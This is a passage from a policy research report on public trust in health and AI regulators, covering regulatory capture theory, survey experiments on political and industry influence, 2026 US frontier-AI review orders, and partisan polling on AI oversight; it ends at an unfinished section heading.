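A February survey of 1,650 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found significantly more confidence in career scientists at the CDC, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health than in the agencies' leaders. About two-thirds were confident that the scientists were giving the public trustworthy information, and about four in ten said the same of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. When a survey asks only about "the FDA," respondents have to decide whether they are judging its scientists or its leaders.

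### What caused the falls

The fall in trust after 2024 has little to do with the 2020 authorizations. Trust in the CDC's recommendations had been steady for three years after the height of the pandemic, and it fell sharply only when Kennedy replaced the agency's leaders and narrowed its vaccine recommendations. The losses were almost entirely among Democrats and independents, as one would expect if the new leadership caused them. The FDA, meanwhile, was ending emergency status. It revoked the remaining emergency authorizations for COVID-19 vaccines in August 2025, days before Gallup found the agency's rating at a new low.

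Public opinion of other federal institutions was falling too. *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports record lows for trust in all three branches of government, and *U.S. Cabinet Department Job Ratings Worse This Year* (Jones, 2026) reports new lows in job ratings for the Defense, State and Justice Departments. None of those departments authorizes medicines, so part of the latest drop for the CDC and the FDA is probably a drop for the federal government as a whole.

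The fall between 2019 and 2021 is harder to explain because the emergency authorizations came in the middle of it. The CDC offers a rough test because it grants no emergency use authorizations. If the authorizations were the main reason people turned against health agencies, the FDA should have fallen further than the CDC. Gallup asked about 11 other agencies in the same polls, from the Postal Service to the CIA, and their average shows roughly what happened to federal agencies in general.

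| Rated excellent or good | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 | Change 2019–21 | Change 2021–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 64% | 40% | 40% | −24 | 0 |
| FDA | 44% | 40% | 34% | −4 | −6 |
| Average of 11 other agencies | 55% | 45% | 38% | −10 | −7 |

From 2019 to 2021 the CDC's rating fell 24 points and the FDA's fell 4. If the authorizations had caused the decline, we would expect the FDA, which issued them, to have fallen further than the CDC. The other agencies fell 10 points, so the CDC did 14 points worse than they did and the FDA did 6 points better. A change of 4 points between two polls of this size is within sampling error, so the FDA's rating may not have fallen at all.

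The FDA lost 6 points from 2021 to 2024, about as much as the average agency, so the figures do not support the idea that the authorizations damaged trust gradually as people learned more about what had happened. The FDA also had other troubles in those years, including criticism of its slow response to contamination at a baby-formula plant in 2022.

The FDA's positive rating fell less than the other agencies' average, and the CDC's fell more, even when each loss is measured as a share of the starting level. By 2024 the FDA had lost 23 percent of its positive rating (10 points out of 44), the other agencies 30 percent on average, and the CDC 38 percent. Measuring losses this way partly corrects for the FDA having less room to fall, since it began at 44 percent and the CDC at 64.

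The comparison has two worse weaknesses. First, it measures only the net effect of everything the FDA did, and the agency used emergency authorization for the vaccines as well as for hydroxychloroquine. Gratitude for the vaccines could have hidden a loss of trust over the two failed treatments. Second, people may not distinguish between the agencies. William Feldman and colleagues found in 2022 that trust in the CDC was the strongest correlate of trust in the FDA, and the CDC was the agency that urged Americans to take the vaccines the FDA had authorized. Some people who were angry about rushed vaccines may have blamed the CDC.

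Several other causes could have lowered the CDC's rating without any help from the FDA:

- The pandemic itself was a cause, since people tend to blame a disease agency for a disease, as the Ebola poll of 2014 suggests.
- The CDC changed its advice, most visibly on masks. It recommended them in April 2020 after earlier advising healthy people against them, told vaccinated people in May 2021 that they could mostly stop wearing them, and partly reversed itself that July.
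- Vaccine mandates divided the country. Biden announced the largest ones on 9 September 2021, in the middle of Gallup's interviews, and KFF found that only 29 percent of Republicans supported the one for large employers.
- The presidency had changed hands. According to Gallup, Republicans' ratings of the 13 agencies fell by an average of 25 points between 2019 and 2021.

Republicans' rating of the CDC fell by 57 points, compared with an average fall of 25 points for all agencies, so a change of president can explain less than half of the CDC's decline. The other 32 points must come from something particular to the CDC or to the pandemic, but Gallup's data cannot separate the effects of masks, mandates and the disease.

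The CDC is also an imperfect comparison, because it used emergency powers of its own. In September 2020 it imposed a nationwide ban on evicting many tenants who could not pay, on the theory that evictions would spread the virus. The Supreme Court ended the ban on 26 August 2021, six days before Gallup's interviewers started calling, finding that the agency had probably exceeded its authority. The CDC also issued the orders that let border officials turn migrants away and that required masks on planes and trains. These measures restricted what people could do, while the FDA's authorizations gave them products they could refuse, and the CDC lost far more support than the FDA. With only two agencies and so many other causes, that may be a coincidence. But emergency measures for frontier models will mostly be restrictions, so the CDC's experience may be a better guide to them than the FDA's.

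## Perceived capture by industry or politicians

People may lose trust in a regulator if they believe it serves the industry it regulates, or the politicians in charge, instead of the public. This belief is called perceived capture. In August 2020, more than a quarter of Americans told Morning Consult that political pressure, not science, drove the FDA's decisions on COVID-19 treatments and vaccines. Emergency exceptions tend to encourage perceived capture, even when officials have done nothing wrong.

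### What capture means

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually acquired by the industry it governs and is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Governments can do things for companies that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out new competitors.

One of Stigler's examples is the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing short-distance freight to them. States with longer average rail hauls, where trucks were less of a threat, tended to allow heavier trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railroad. A truck does the same damage to a road whichever stations it serves, so concern for the roads cannot explain that difference.

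Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, but it became the standard reference for the idea. He also thought researchers should work out what a regulation was for by looking at who gained from it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this makes capture far too easy to find, because almost any regulation makes somebody richer. In their definition, capture happens when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. A researcher who claims that this has happened should

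- give an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken,
- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's,
- show that the industry meant this to happen and did enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

Few accusations of capture meet that standard. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, since with age it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars quoted the letter for decades as evidence that the railroads had captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one interested observer predicted capture.

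They also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it completely. Proof that an agency is captured is therefore not enough to justify abolishing it.

The public interest is the hardest part of a capture claim to establish. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking for it in the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works reasonably well for drugs, which by law must be safe and effective. Congress has passed no statute on how safe a frontier model must be, so anyone who says that AI companies have captured the government has to supply their own account of the public interest, which opponents can reject.

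### Industry influence and political control

Stigler noted that a state sometimes singles out an industry "to be used for alien purposes". Politicians then use the regulator for their own ends, and the industry may be the victim. Critics of the FDA's decisions in 2020 mostly suspected influence from the White House rather than from drug companies.

Political control is harder to condemn than industry capture, because voters elect politicians partly to direct agencies. A president who tells a regulator to prioritize cyberattacks is doing that job. Political control becomes objectionable when politicians divert a regulator from its legal task to help themselves, their party or their friends.

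Capture and the perception of capture can each occur without the other. Suppose an AI agency cuts its review of one company's model from 90 days to five, saying that power companies need the model to repair their software before attackers strike.

| | The public suspects capture | The public does not suspect it |
|---|---|---|
| **The agency is captured** | The company's lobbyists exaggerated the danger to get the model out early, and a newspaper prints their emails. | The lobbyists did the same, but the announcement sounds technical and nobody looks into it. |
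| **The agency is not captured** | The danger is real, but the agency's director used to work for the company. | The danger is real, and outside experts confirm it. |

The table also applies to political control, with the president's aides in place of the lobbyists. A poll can show whether the public thinks a regulator is captured (the column), but not whether it actually is (the row). A captured agency would have excellent ratings if nobody suspected it, while a badly chosen director would give an honest agency poor ones.

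Exceptions invite suspicion partly because they give officials discretion. Under an ordinary rule, outsiders know roughly what officials ought to decide. When officials set the rule aside, people look for another explanation of the decision, and favoritism or hostility is an obvious one. Haste adds to the suspicion because rushed officials will call people they already know, who are likely to work for the largest companies. Secrecy then hides evidence that might clear the officials. An exception also usually has an identifiable winner, either the company whose product comes out early or the competitors of the company whose product officials have blocked.

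An emergency exception granted quickly, secretly and in one company's favor is poor evidence of capture, because an honest official facing a real attack might act the same way. Carpenter and Moss compare such evidence to a bitter argument between a father and son a few days before the father's murder, which would justify questioning the son but not convicting him on that basis alone.

### Experiments on political control

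In *Politics of Food*, Burnitt, Gars and Stalinski (2025) used a real decision to vary the politician while keeping the science constant. Under both Donald Trump and Joe Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had defended spraying citrus trees with antibiotics to fight a disease called citrus greening, relying on the same scientific evidence each time. The researchers recruited 5,566 Democrats online. About 40 percent read the arguments as coming from the EPA under Trump and another 40 percent as coming from the EPA under Biden, each with a photograph of the president. The rest, a control group, read only about the disease and the spraying.

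| Result among Democrats | Biden's EPA | Trump's EPA |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted spraying to remain legal | 28.6% | 21.1% |
| Share of a $1 bonus given to a group that opposes spraying | 34.3% | 39.4% |
| Average value placed on an $8 gift card for orange juice | $1.61 | $1.69 |

Support was about a quarter lower when the president was Trump. Respondents also trusted the EPA's scientific evaluation less, although they had read the same evidence. Distrust of the regulator affected what they wanted from government and which group they gave money to. A few days later, in a survey that seemed unrelated, the researchers measured how much respondents would pay for orange juice and found an average difference of 8 cents, which is not statistically significant.

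The control group did not read the EPA's arguments, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gap came from Trump's name lowering trust and how much from Biden's raising it. The experiment also included no Republicans, because the survey platform had too few. Television news links agencies to presidents much as the experiment's photographs did. Between 2009 and 2024, when American news programs mentioned an agency's regulation, they named a presidential administration within the same 15 seconds in 37 percent of cases.

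People may care less about whether an agency gives in to politicians than about who the politicians are. Mazepus and Rimkutė (2026), in *Bureaucratic Responsiveness and Legitimacy*, told 1,519 people in Slovakia and Finland that their national parliament was pressing the European Food Safety Authority to change its advice on storing aged meat. The agency gave in to the pressure in some versions and refused in others. Neither response directly affected how legitimate people thought the agency was. An endorsement from respected outside scientists raised its perceived legitimacy, as did a warm tone in its messages. Aged meat is a dull subject, which may explain part of the result, and some respondents may have thought a parliament was entitled to press an agency.

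Regulators can also try to look independent by explaining the laws that protect them from politicians. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues tested this in *Independent agencies, credible policies?* with about 5,000 people in the Netherlands, Sweden, Ireland and France, a few weeks after the EU cleared the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine. Some read about the European Medicines Agency's formal independence from EU institutions and member states, while others read neutral facts about the agency. The information about independence changed how independent people thought the agency was. But people can believe an agency is independent without believing what it says about a vaccine. In another article with the same main title, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc argue that an agency's credibility also depends on whether its conclusions match what people already thought.

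### Experiments on industry influence

In June 2020, Zeitlin, van der Duin and colleagues asked 9,022 adults in six EU countries to judge procedures for approving pesticides (*Governance Reforms and Public Acceptance of Regulatory Decisions*). Each respondent rated six procedures with randomly assigned features. The table shows how much some of these features changed the share of people who supported a procedure.

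| Feature of the procedure | Compared with | Change in support (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after approval, with possible withdrawal | No monitoring | +22.1 |
| All relevant scientific studies count | Only the manufacturer's studies | +15.2 |
| Only an independent public body's studies count | Only the manufacturer's studies | +15.1 |
| The EU and national governments decide together | National governments decide alone | +6.1 |
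| Food prices rise by 3% | Prices stay the same | −7.7 |

People strongly disliked a procedure that relied on the manufacturer alone. They did not seem to mind the use of the manufacturer's studies, since support was nearly the same whether regulators considered them alongside other research or excluded them. Avoiding sole reliance on the manufacturer raised support about twice as much as avoiding a 3 percent rise in food prices, though people may accept higher prices more readily in a hypothetical choice than in a real one.

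Zeitlin and colleagues then asked people whether they would accept a decision they disliked on glyphosate, a controversial weedkiller, if regulators made it under a procedure they had rated highly. Those who supported the procedure more strongly were more willing to accept the decision. This result is weaker evidence because each person saw one of their favorite procedures instead of a random one, and people who rate procedures generously may also be more accepting of decisions.

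*Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making* (Beyers and Arras, 2020) reports an experiment in Belgium on a rule banning plastic food packaging. People found the procedure more acceptable when the regulator had consulted outside groups, especially when both business and consumer groups took part. The type of consultation did not directly affect whether they accepted the ban. Beyers and Arras also describe a survey experiment on climate policy in China, in which Thomas Bernauer and colleagues found that people viewed the process more negatively when only business representatives took part.

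The best evidence that perceived capture need not destroy legitimacy comes from Árvai, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Industry-Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate*. They showed people imaginary EPA advisory boards with different proportions of industry and academic scientists. Respondents thought the boards with mostly industry scientists were more eager to protect business, but the mix had no detectable effect on how legitimate a board seemed or how satisfied people were with it. People instead judged boards by their advice, giving higher ratings to those that recommended stricter rules.

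If people judge AI regulators in the same way, they will be more forgiving of an industry-friendly agency when it blocks a model than when it rushes a model's release. The Chinese and European results suggest that they would still dislike the procedure. Nobody has tested this with an emergency. The closest work on AI is Rozas and Pérez-Durán's *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, a conjoint experiment in which 1,200 people in Spain evaluated imaginary EU regulators that differed in who sat on their boards and whether their decisions were binding.

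### The executive order of May 2026

The clearest sign of industry influence on American AI policy in 2026 came on 21 May, when President Trump withdrew an executive order on frontier AI hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders.

BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, compared the withdrawn draft with the order Trump signed on 2 June. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other outside partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30. The other notable change was that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would take part through the secretary of commerce. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry but thought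 Sacks had still lost overall, because Trump had signed practically the same document.

By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is strong evidence of influence but much weaker evidence of capture. Policy moved toward what companies wanted, and the reported calls suggest that some companies caused the change. But it is unclear whether the change harmed the public. A 90-day review gives testers more time to find dangers, but it could also make hospitals and banks wait two more months for a tool for repairing software.

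The industry was also divided. Several companies had planned to send executives to the May ceremony, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026), and OpenAI welcomed the final order. Still, someone who knew only that the president had dropped a safety order after calls from technology leaders would have good reason to be suspicious.

### Criticism of the June and July interventions

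In June, critics shifted from accusing companies of influencing the president to accusing him of controlling companies. On the day Trump signed the order, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told O'Brien that its vague criteria could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the Pentagon over a contract. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models.

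The Cato Institute argued afterward that the government could punish any AI company it disliked, because it had published no standard for what makes a model dangerous and offered no real way to appeal. Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get its models back. Cato dislikes FDA-style approval of AI, but it considers the current arrangement worse in some ways, because the FDA works under a law, has to decide on technical grounds and answers to Congress.

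The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the political left. It puts more weight on the limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's request "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. Such clearance is in practice a license if companies wait for it, even if no law requires one.

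The Center also worries about favoritism. For example, the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee, or hold back one company's model while releasing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, and the Center offers no evidence that anything like them has happened. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

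The two think tanks agree that the voluntary system is disguised licensing and that Congress should replace it. Cato wants clear rules that cover only significant risks and leave development to industry, while the Center wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override.

The administration rejects the description. The June order says it authorizes no mandatory licensing, and the White House posted the day it was signed, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." It said such overreach would chill free speech and innovation, and that companies would voluntarily share their most capable cyber models to help protect critical infrastructure. On this account, the export controls were a separate response to a particular security risk, and officials lifted them after evaluating that risk.

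OpenAI also had to delay its new model, even though it had signed a contract with the Defense Department while Anthropic was fighting with the department. This is some evidence against the theory that the government was simply punishing Anthropic. A real fear of what these models could do would explain both cases, but not why one company got a request and the other an order on a Friday evening. One possible reason is that Anthropic's models were already in use and OpenAI's was not. To judge the government's motives, outsiders would need to know whether officials applied the same tests to both companies' models, but the government has not published its testing framework.

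Political control can also encourage industry capture. If one official can block or clear a model without giving reasons, access to that official becomes very valuable, and the companies with the best connections will benefit most. The calls in May and the private talks in June may therefore result from the same weakness.

### How AI companies influence policy

Companies can influence AI policy through channels other than phone calls to the president. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. These counts don't measure how well each channel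 works.

The experts mainly feared that companies would get weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals over others. Stigler had expected industries to seek rules that kept competitors out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such barriers in recent decades, and that many other interest groups would also pressure a central AI regulator. The dispute over the May order fits the experts' fear better than Stigler's theory, because companies were asking for a shorter review.

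Influence over research is harder for the public to see. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an article by 17 researchers that called for AI policy based on science and evidence. The article did not disclose that five of them had ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had cofounded AI companies. The article's arguments may still be right, but a legislator who thought all 17 were disinterested academics would have given it too much weight.

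### Expertise and early access

Officials can reply that they must work closely with AI companies. Only the developer has a model before its release, and many of the people who know how to test one have worked for a developer. Regulators elsewhere have the same problem. *Who feeds information to regulators?* (2019) starts from the fact that agencies rely on the industries they regulate for information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) considers AI especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

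Research on the "revolving door", the movement of people between regulators and industry, finds both benefits and drawbacks. It mostly measures how these moves affect decisions and contracts, not what the public thinks of them. Emery and Faccio (2024), in *Exposing The Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, traced the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate jobs. Companies were more likely to win government contracts after appointing someone who had left an agency within the past two years. Emery and Faccio think this is because former officials bring useful knowledge. But companies were also more likely to renegotiate the simpler contracts they signed after such appointments, at a cost to the government.

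People who move from industry into government can bring blind spots. According to Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*, an accountant at the Securities and Exchange Commission who used to work for Deloitte is less likely to notice an error in a company's accounts if Deloitte audited them. The effect occurs even when the accountant has nothing to gain, and fades with years in government. An AI agency that hired most of its testers from the same two or three companies last year should expect something similar.

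Contact with companies is not itself capture, as the objection says. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, it becomes capture when companies use it to turn regulation away from the public interest. Outsiders usually cannot observe this directly, but they can check whether a regulator also gets information from people with no stake in the outcome, and whether it ever decides against the companies it works with. The Commerce Department did decide against one in June, when it issued its order against Anthropic. Whatever was wrong with the order, Anthropic had plainly not captured the department.

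The public can ask whether a company is able to punish a regulator for an unwelcome finding. A developer that dislikes the conclusions of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation can decline its next tests, but a provider that refuses the European Commission's demands for information risks a fine.

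## Partisan division and AI oversight

Whether people think politicians control a regulator too closely depends partly on whether they like those politicians. Partisan polarization is a widening gap between supporters of different parties in how they judge the same institution or policy. It differs from low trust, and a regulator can face either without the other.

Suppose a country's voters divide evenly between two parties, and 40 percent of all voters trust each of two agencies. Trust in the first agency is 40 percent in both parties, while trust in the second is 70 percent in the governing party and 10 percent in the opposition. The first agency might gain trust in both parties by doing better work. The second agency's figures may swap between the parties if the opposition wins the next election, and a poll that published only totals would still show 40 percent for both agencies.

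Americans' trust in the federal government depends partly on which party holds the presidency. According to Gallup figures in the Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points*, the share of Republicans who trusted the government to handle international problems rose from 20 percent in 2024, under Joe Biden, to 84 percent in 2025, under Donald Trump. Over the same period, the share of Democrats who trusted it to handle domestic problems fell from 69 percent to 13 percent. By 2026, the parties had also swapped places in their trust in the CDC, and both rated it far lower than in 2019.

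### How party cues work

Most people have no settled view on how long the government should test an AI model before its release, so they rely on party cues instead of working one out. They come to support a policy after learning that a leader they favor supports it, or turn against it after learning that a leader they dislike does.

Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, describe two leading explanations for why leaders' endorsements influence opinion. In the "identity" model, people match their opinions to those of their group. In the "inference" model, they treat a leader's position as evidence about the policy. For example, a voter who has agreed with a senator on nine of ten issues can reasonably guess that they will agree on the next one.

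Both explanations predict that the parties will split, so an ordinary poll cannot distinguish between them. They differ on what might close the gap. If people are making inferences from party cues, they should rely on those cues much less once they have good information about the policy. Loyalty to a group, however, could survive any amount of information.

Partisan cues also require party leaders to disagree publicly. If both parties' leaders back a policy, or if nobody hears what they think of it, their supporters have no party line to follow.

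### Endorsements of a fast-tracked vaccine

Baxter-King and colleagues tested how endorsements affect people's willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. From 1 to 17 October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, they asked 14,946 American adults how likely they would be to take a safe and effective vaccine that became available through "a fast-track approval process". Everyone read that the vaccine was free, had only mild side effects and protected for at least a year. They randomly assigned each person either no endorser or one of seven: Trump, Anthony Fauci, the two men together, the person's own physician, pharmacy or health insurer, or religious leaders.

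About two-thirds of participants whose description named no endorser said they would probably take the vaccine. Trump's endorsement lowered that share by 9 points, making Democrats less willing and strong Republicans more willing, as one would expect from a party cue. Fauci's endorsement raised willingness by 5.5 points, with no clear difference between the parties. When the description named both men, Fauci's endorsement canceled out the effect of Trump's.

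The second experiment ran from 25 March to 13 April 2021 with 7,249 people who had not yet had a dose. This time the endorsers were Trump, Fauci, Biden, Barack Obama, the basketball player LeBron James and the Univision news anchor Jorge Ramos, plus Fauci paired with either Trump or Biden. None of them clearly raised willingness to get vaccinated on average, and two of the three former or sitting presidents lowered it.

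| Endorser | Survey | Change in willingness (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | October 2020, all adults | −9.2 | −14 to −4 |
| Fauci | October 2020, all adults | +5.5 | +1 to +10 |
| Biden | Spring 2021, unvaccinated adults | −9.7 | −17 to −3 |
| Obama | Spring 2021, unvaccinated adults | −10.9 | −18 to −4 |

Party cues alone do not explain the backlash against Biden's and Obama's vaccine endorsements, which put off unvaccinated Democrats as well as Republicans. Baxter-King and colleagues suggest that Democrats who were still unvaccinated by then may have had little attachment to their party. Alternatively, people may have taken any endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine.

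The two experiments cannot show that the effect of cues changed over the winter, since many of the people most willing to be vaccinated had already had their shots by the spring. The researchers did not preregister their analyses. They asked respondents about their party only after showing them the endorsements, which could have affected some of the answers.

Advice from an agency, by contrast, had about the same effect on Republicans as on Democrats in both June and September 2021. In June the same researchers asked 30,857 adults to choose among three rules on wearing masks indoors, and told a random half which one the CDC recommended. Knowing the recommendation raised support for that rule by 6 points. In September, after the CDC had changed its advice, knowing the new recommendation raised support for the new rule by 1.5 points.

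Few Republicans still approved of the CDC's work by then, but even Republicans were apparently somewhat willing to follow its advice when no politician's name was attached. But the September effect was very small, and some respondents may have just picked the answer that looked official.

### What the parties want from AI rules

When pollsters describe a rule for AI without saying who proposed it, Democrats and Republicans mostly give similar answers. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, the two days before the government blocked Fable 5. In each party, 72 percent of voters supported mandatory safety tests before a model's release. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support government testing for national security, at 65 percent compared with 56 percent.

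The institute favors regulation and uses its polling to promote particular bills, as in *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*. Most of the June questions forced a choice between two policies. One question offered either safety standards, including guardrails to stop people from using AI to make bioweapons, or no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal. Respondents preferred the standards by 78 percent to 8, but few people would pick the option without the protection against bioweapons.

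The question on mandatory tests asked only for support or opposition, so its 72 percent is easier to take at face value. But the sample included only about 339 Republicans. If it had a similar number of Democrats, the identical figures could reflect a true gap between the parties of up to about 9 points in either direction.

Other pollsters found somewhat larger differences. In April, Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) reported that 65 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans wanted government to regulate AI "significantly". The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that, in a survey of 1,330 citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026, 77 percent of Democrats, 72 percent of independents and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Some of the 24-point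 gap between Democrats and Republicans may reflect dislike of Trump more than a desire for rules, because respondents were judging his government.

### When questions name a leader

The same Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris, who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better or worse job of regulating AI than he had. Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have done better, a 65-point gap.

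This 65-point gap mostly measures which candidate people prefer. Majorities of both parties wanted more AI oversight, so the gap doesn't show that they disagree about it by 65 points. It was the smallest gap on any issue in that part of the survey, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. On AI, 22 percent of each party thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump, compared with 6 or 7 percent on immigration.

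Disputes between the government and a company also divide the parties. On 25 February, as the Pentagon threatened Anthropic over the military use of its models, Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) asked 1,976 adults about AI and the armed forces. In each party, 81 percent said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force. But 57 percent of Democrats opposed using emergency laws to make AI companies comply, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. That question comes closest to asking about an emergency exception, but in February the government wanted wider use of the company's models, while in June it blocked them.

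Two weeks later, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* surveyed 1,541 registered voters about the dispute and named Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Democrats sided with Anthropic over Hegseth by 78 percent to 4 percent, while Republicans sided with Hegseth by 62 percent to 14 percent.

The table arranges these and two later results by the size of the party gap.

| Opinion, with the month of the survey in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
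|---|---|---|---|
| Supports mandatory tests before release (June) | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| Government should be able to block a model found to pose a risk (June) | 83% | 80% | 3 |
| Safety matters more than innovation in AI (September) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (February–March) | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Opposes emergency laws to make AI companies comply (February) | 57% | 29% | 28 |
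| Sides with Anthropic over Hegseth (March) | 78% | 14% | 64 |
| Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump (February–March) | 73% | 8% | 65 |

The partisan gaps are small for general rules, larger for judgments of the current government and very large for named politicians. That pattern fits the theory of party cues, but it does not prove that the names caused the split, because the questions also differed in subject and none of these polls gave a random half of respondents the same question without the name.

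### AI companies and the change of president

Republicans and Democrats have also grown further apart in their views of AI companies. Axios (2026) reports that in the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point.

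Individual scores are uncertain because about 325 people rated each company, according to The Harris Poll, and each party's score comes from only some of them. The survey ran from 13 February to 3 March, when many people had not yet heard about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so a later survey might find a wider partisan gap for Anthropic.

The best evidence on trust in AI regulation comes from a question that Pew Research Center asked in 2024, under Biden, and again in February 2026, under Trump. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the later poll, which surveyed 5,119 adults. The party figures below come from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*.

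| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The total for companies did not change, but the gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 12. Republicans were more doubtful of the government than Democrats by 16 points in 2024, but by 2026 Democrats were the more doubtful party by 13 points.

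Two months after Trump's inauguration, Republicans and Democrats already differed over whom they trusted to regulate AI. Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that in March 2025, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Yet that June, almost equal shares of Republicans (50 percent) and Democrats (51 percent) were more concerned than excited about AI.

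Even so, doubts about the government's handling of AI depend less on which party holds the presidency than general trust in government does. The share of Democrats lacking confidence on AI rose by 20 points, while Gallup's measure of their trust in the government to handle domestic problems fell by 56 points in a single year. The comparison is rough because the questions differ. Majorities of both parties lacked confidence in AI regulation under both presidents, which suggests that low trust is still a bigger problem for AI oversight than polarization.

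### A test with Bernie Sanders's name

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) included a small experiment on a party cue, run on 18 and 19 June 2026, during the block on Fable 5. All respondents read about a proposed law that would require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a fund owned by the American public. A randomly selected 841 read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the other 849 read only that "a Senator" had. Support was 64 percent with his name and 69 percent without it.

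The standard error shows how much a difference like this would vary by chance from one sample to the next. For two groups of separate people, it is

√(0.69 × 0.31 / 849 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 841) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95 percent margin of 4.5 points, so the name would have lowered support by somewhere between 0.5 and 9.5 points.

That calculation treats the respondents as a simple random sample. Verasight weighted their answers to match the population, which makes the results less precise. Its stated margin for all 1,690 respondents is 2.8 points, while a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of 2.4. Widening the margin for the effect in the same proportion gives about 5.3 points, so the plausible effect runs from a fall of 10.3 points to a rise of 0.3, a range that just includes zero. Verasight would have needed about 1,900 people for each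 version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 5-point difference.

In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 59 percent of Republicans supported the proposal when it was attributed to an unnamed senator, and 48 percent when it was attributed to Sanders. If about 300 Republicans saw each version, the margin of error on that 11-point drop is about 9 points, so Sanders's name probably put some of them off. If Republicans made up between a third and a half of the sample, their drop would explain most or all of the overall drop, and other voters' support would have hardly changed.

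The experiment therefore offers modest evidence that a divisive sponsor can reduce the other party's support for an AI proposal, but it doesn't show why. Sanders, a socialist, has spent decades trying to redistribute wealth, so Republicans may have inferred something about the fund's purpose from his name, as the inference model would predict. The experiment also tested only one politician and one unusual proposal, which had nothing to do with safety. A version with a Republican sponsor would have shown whether Democrats react the same way.

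### Would an emergency exception divide the parties?

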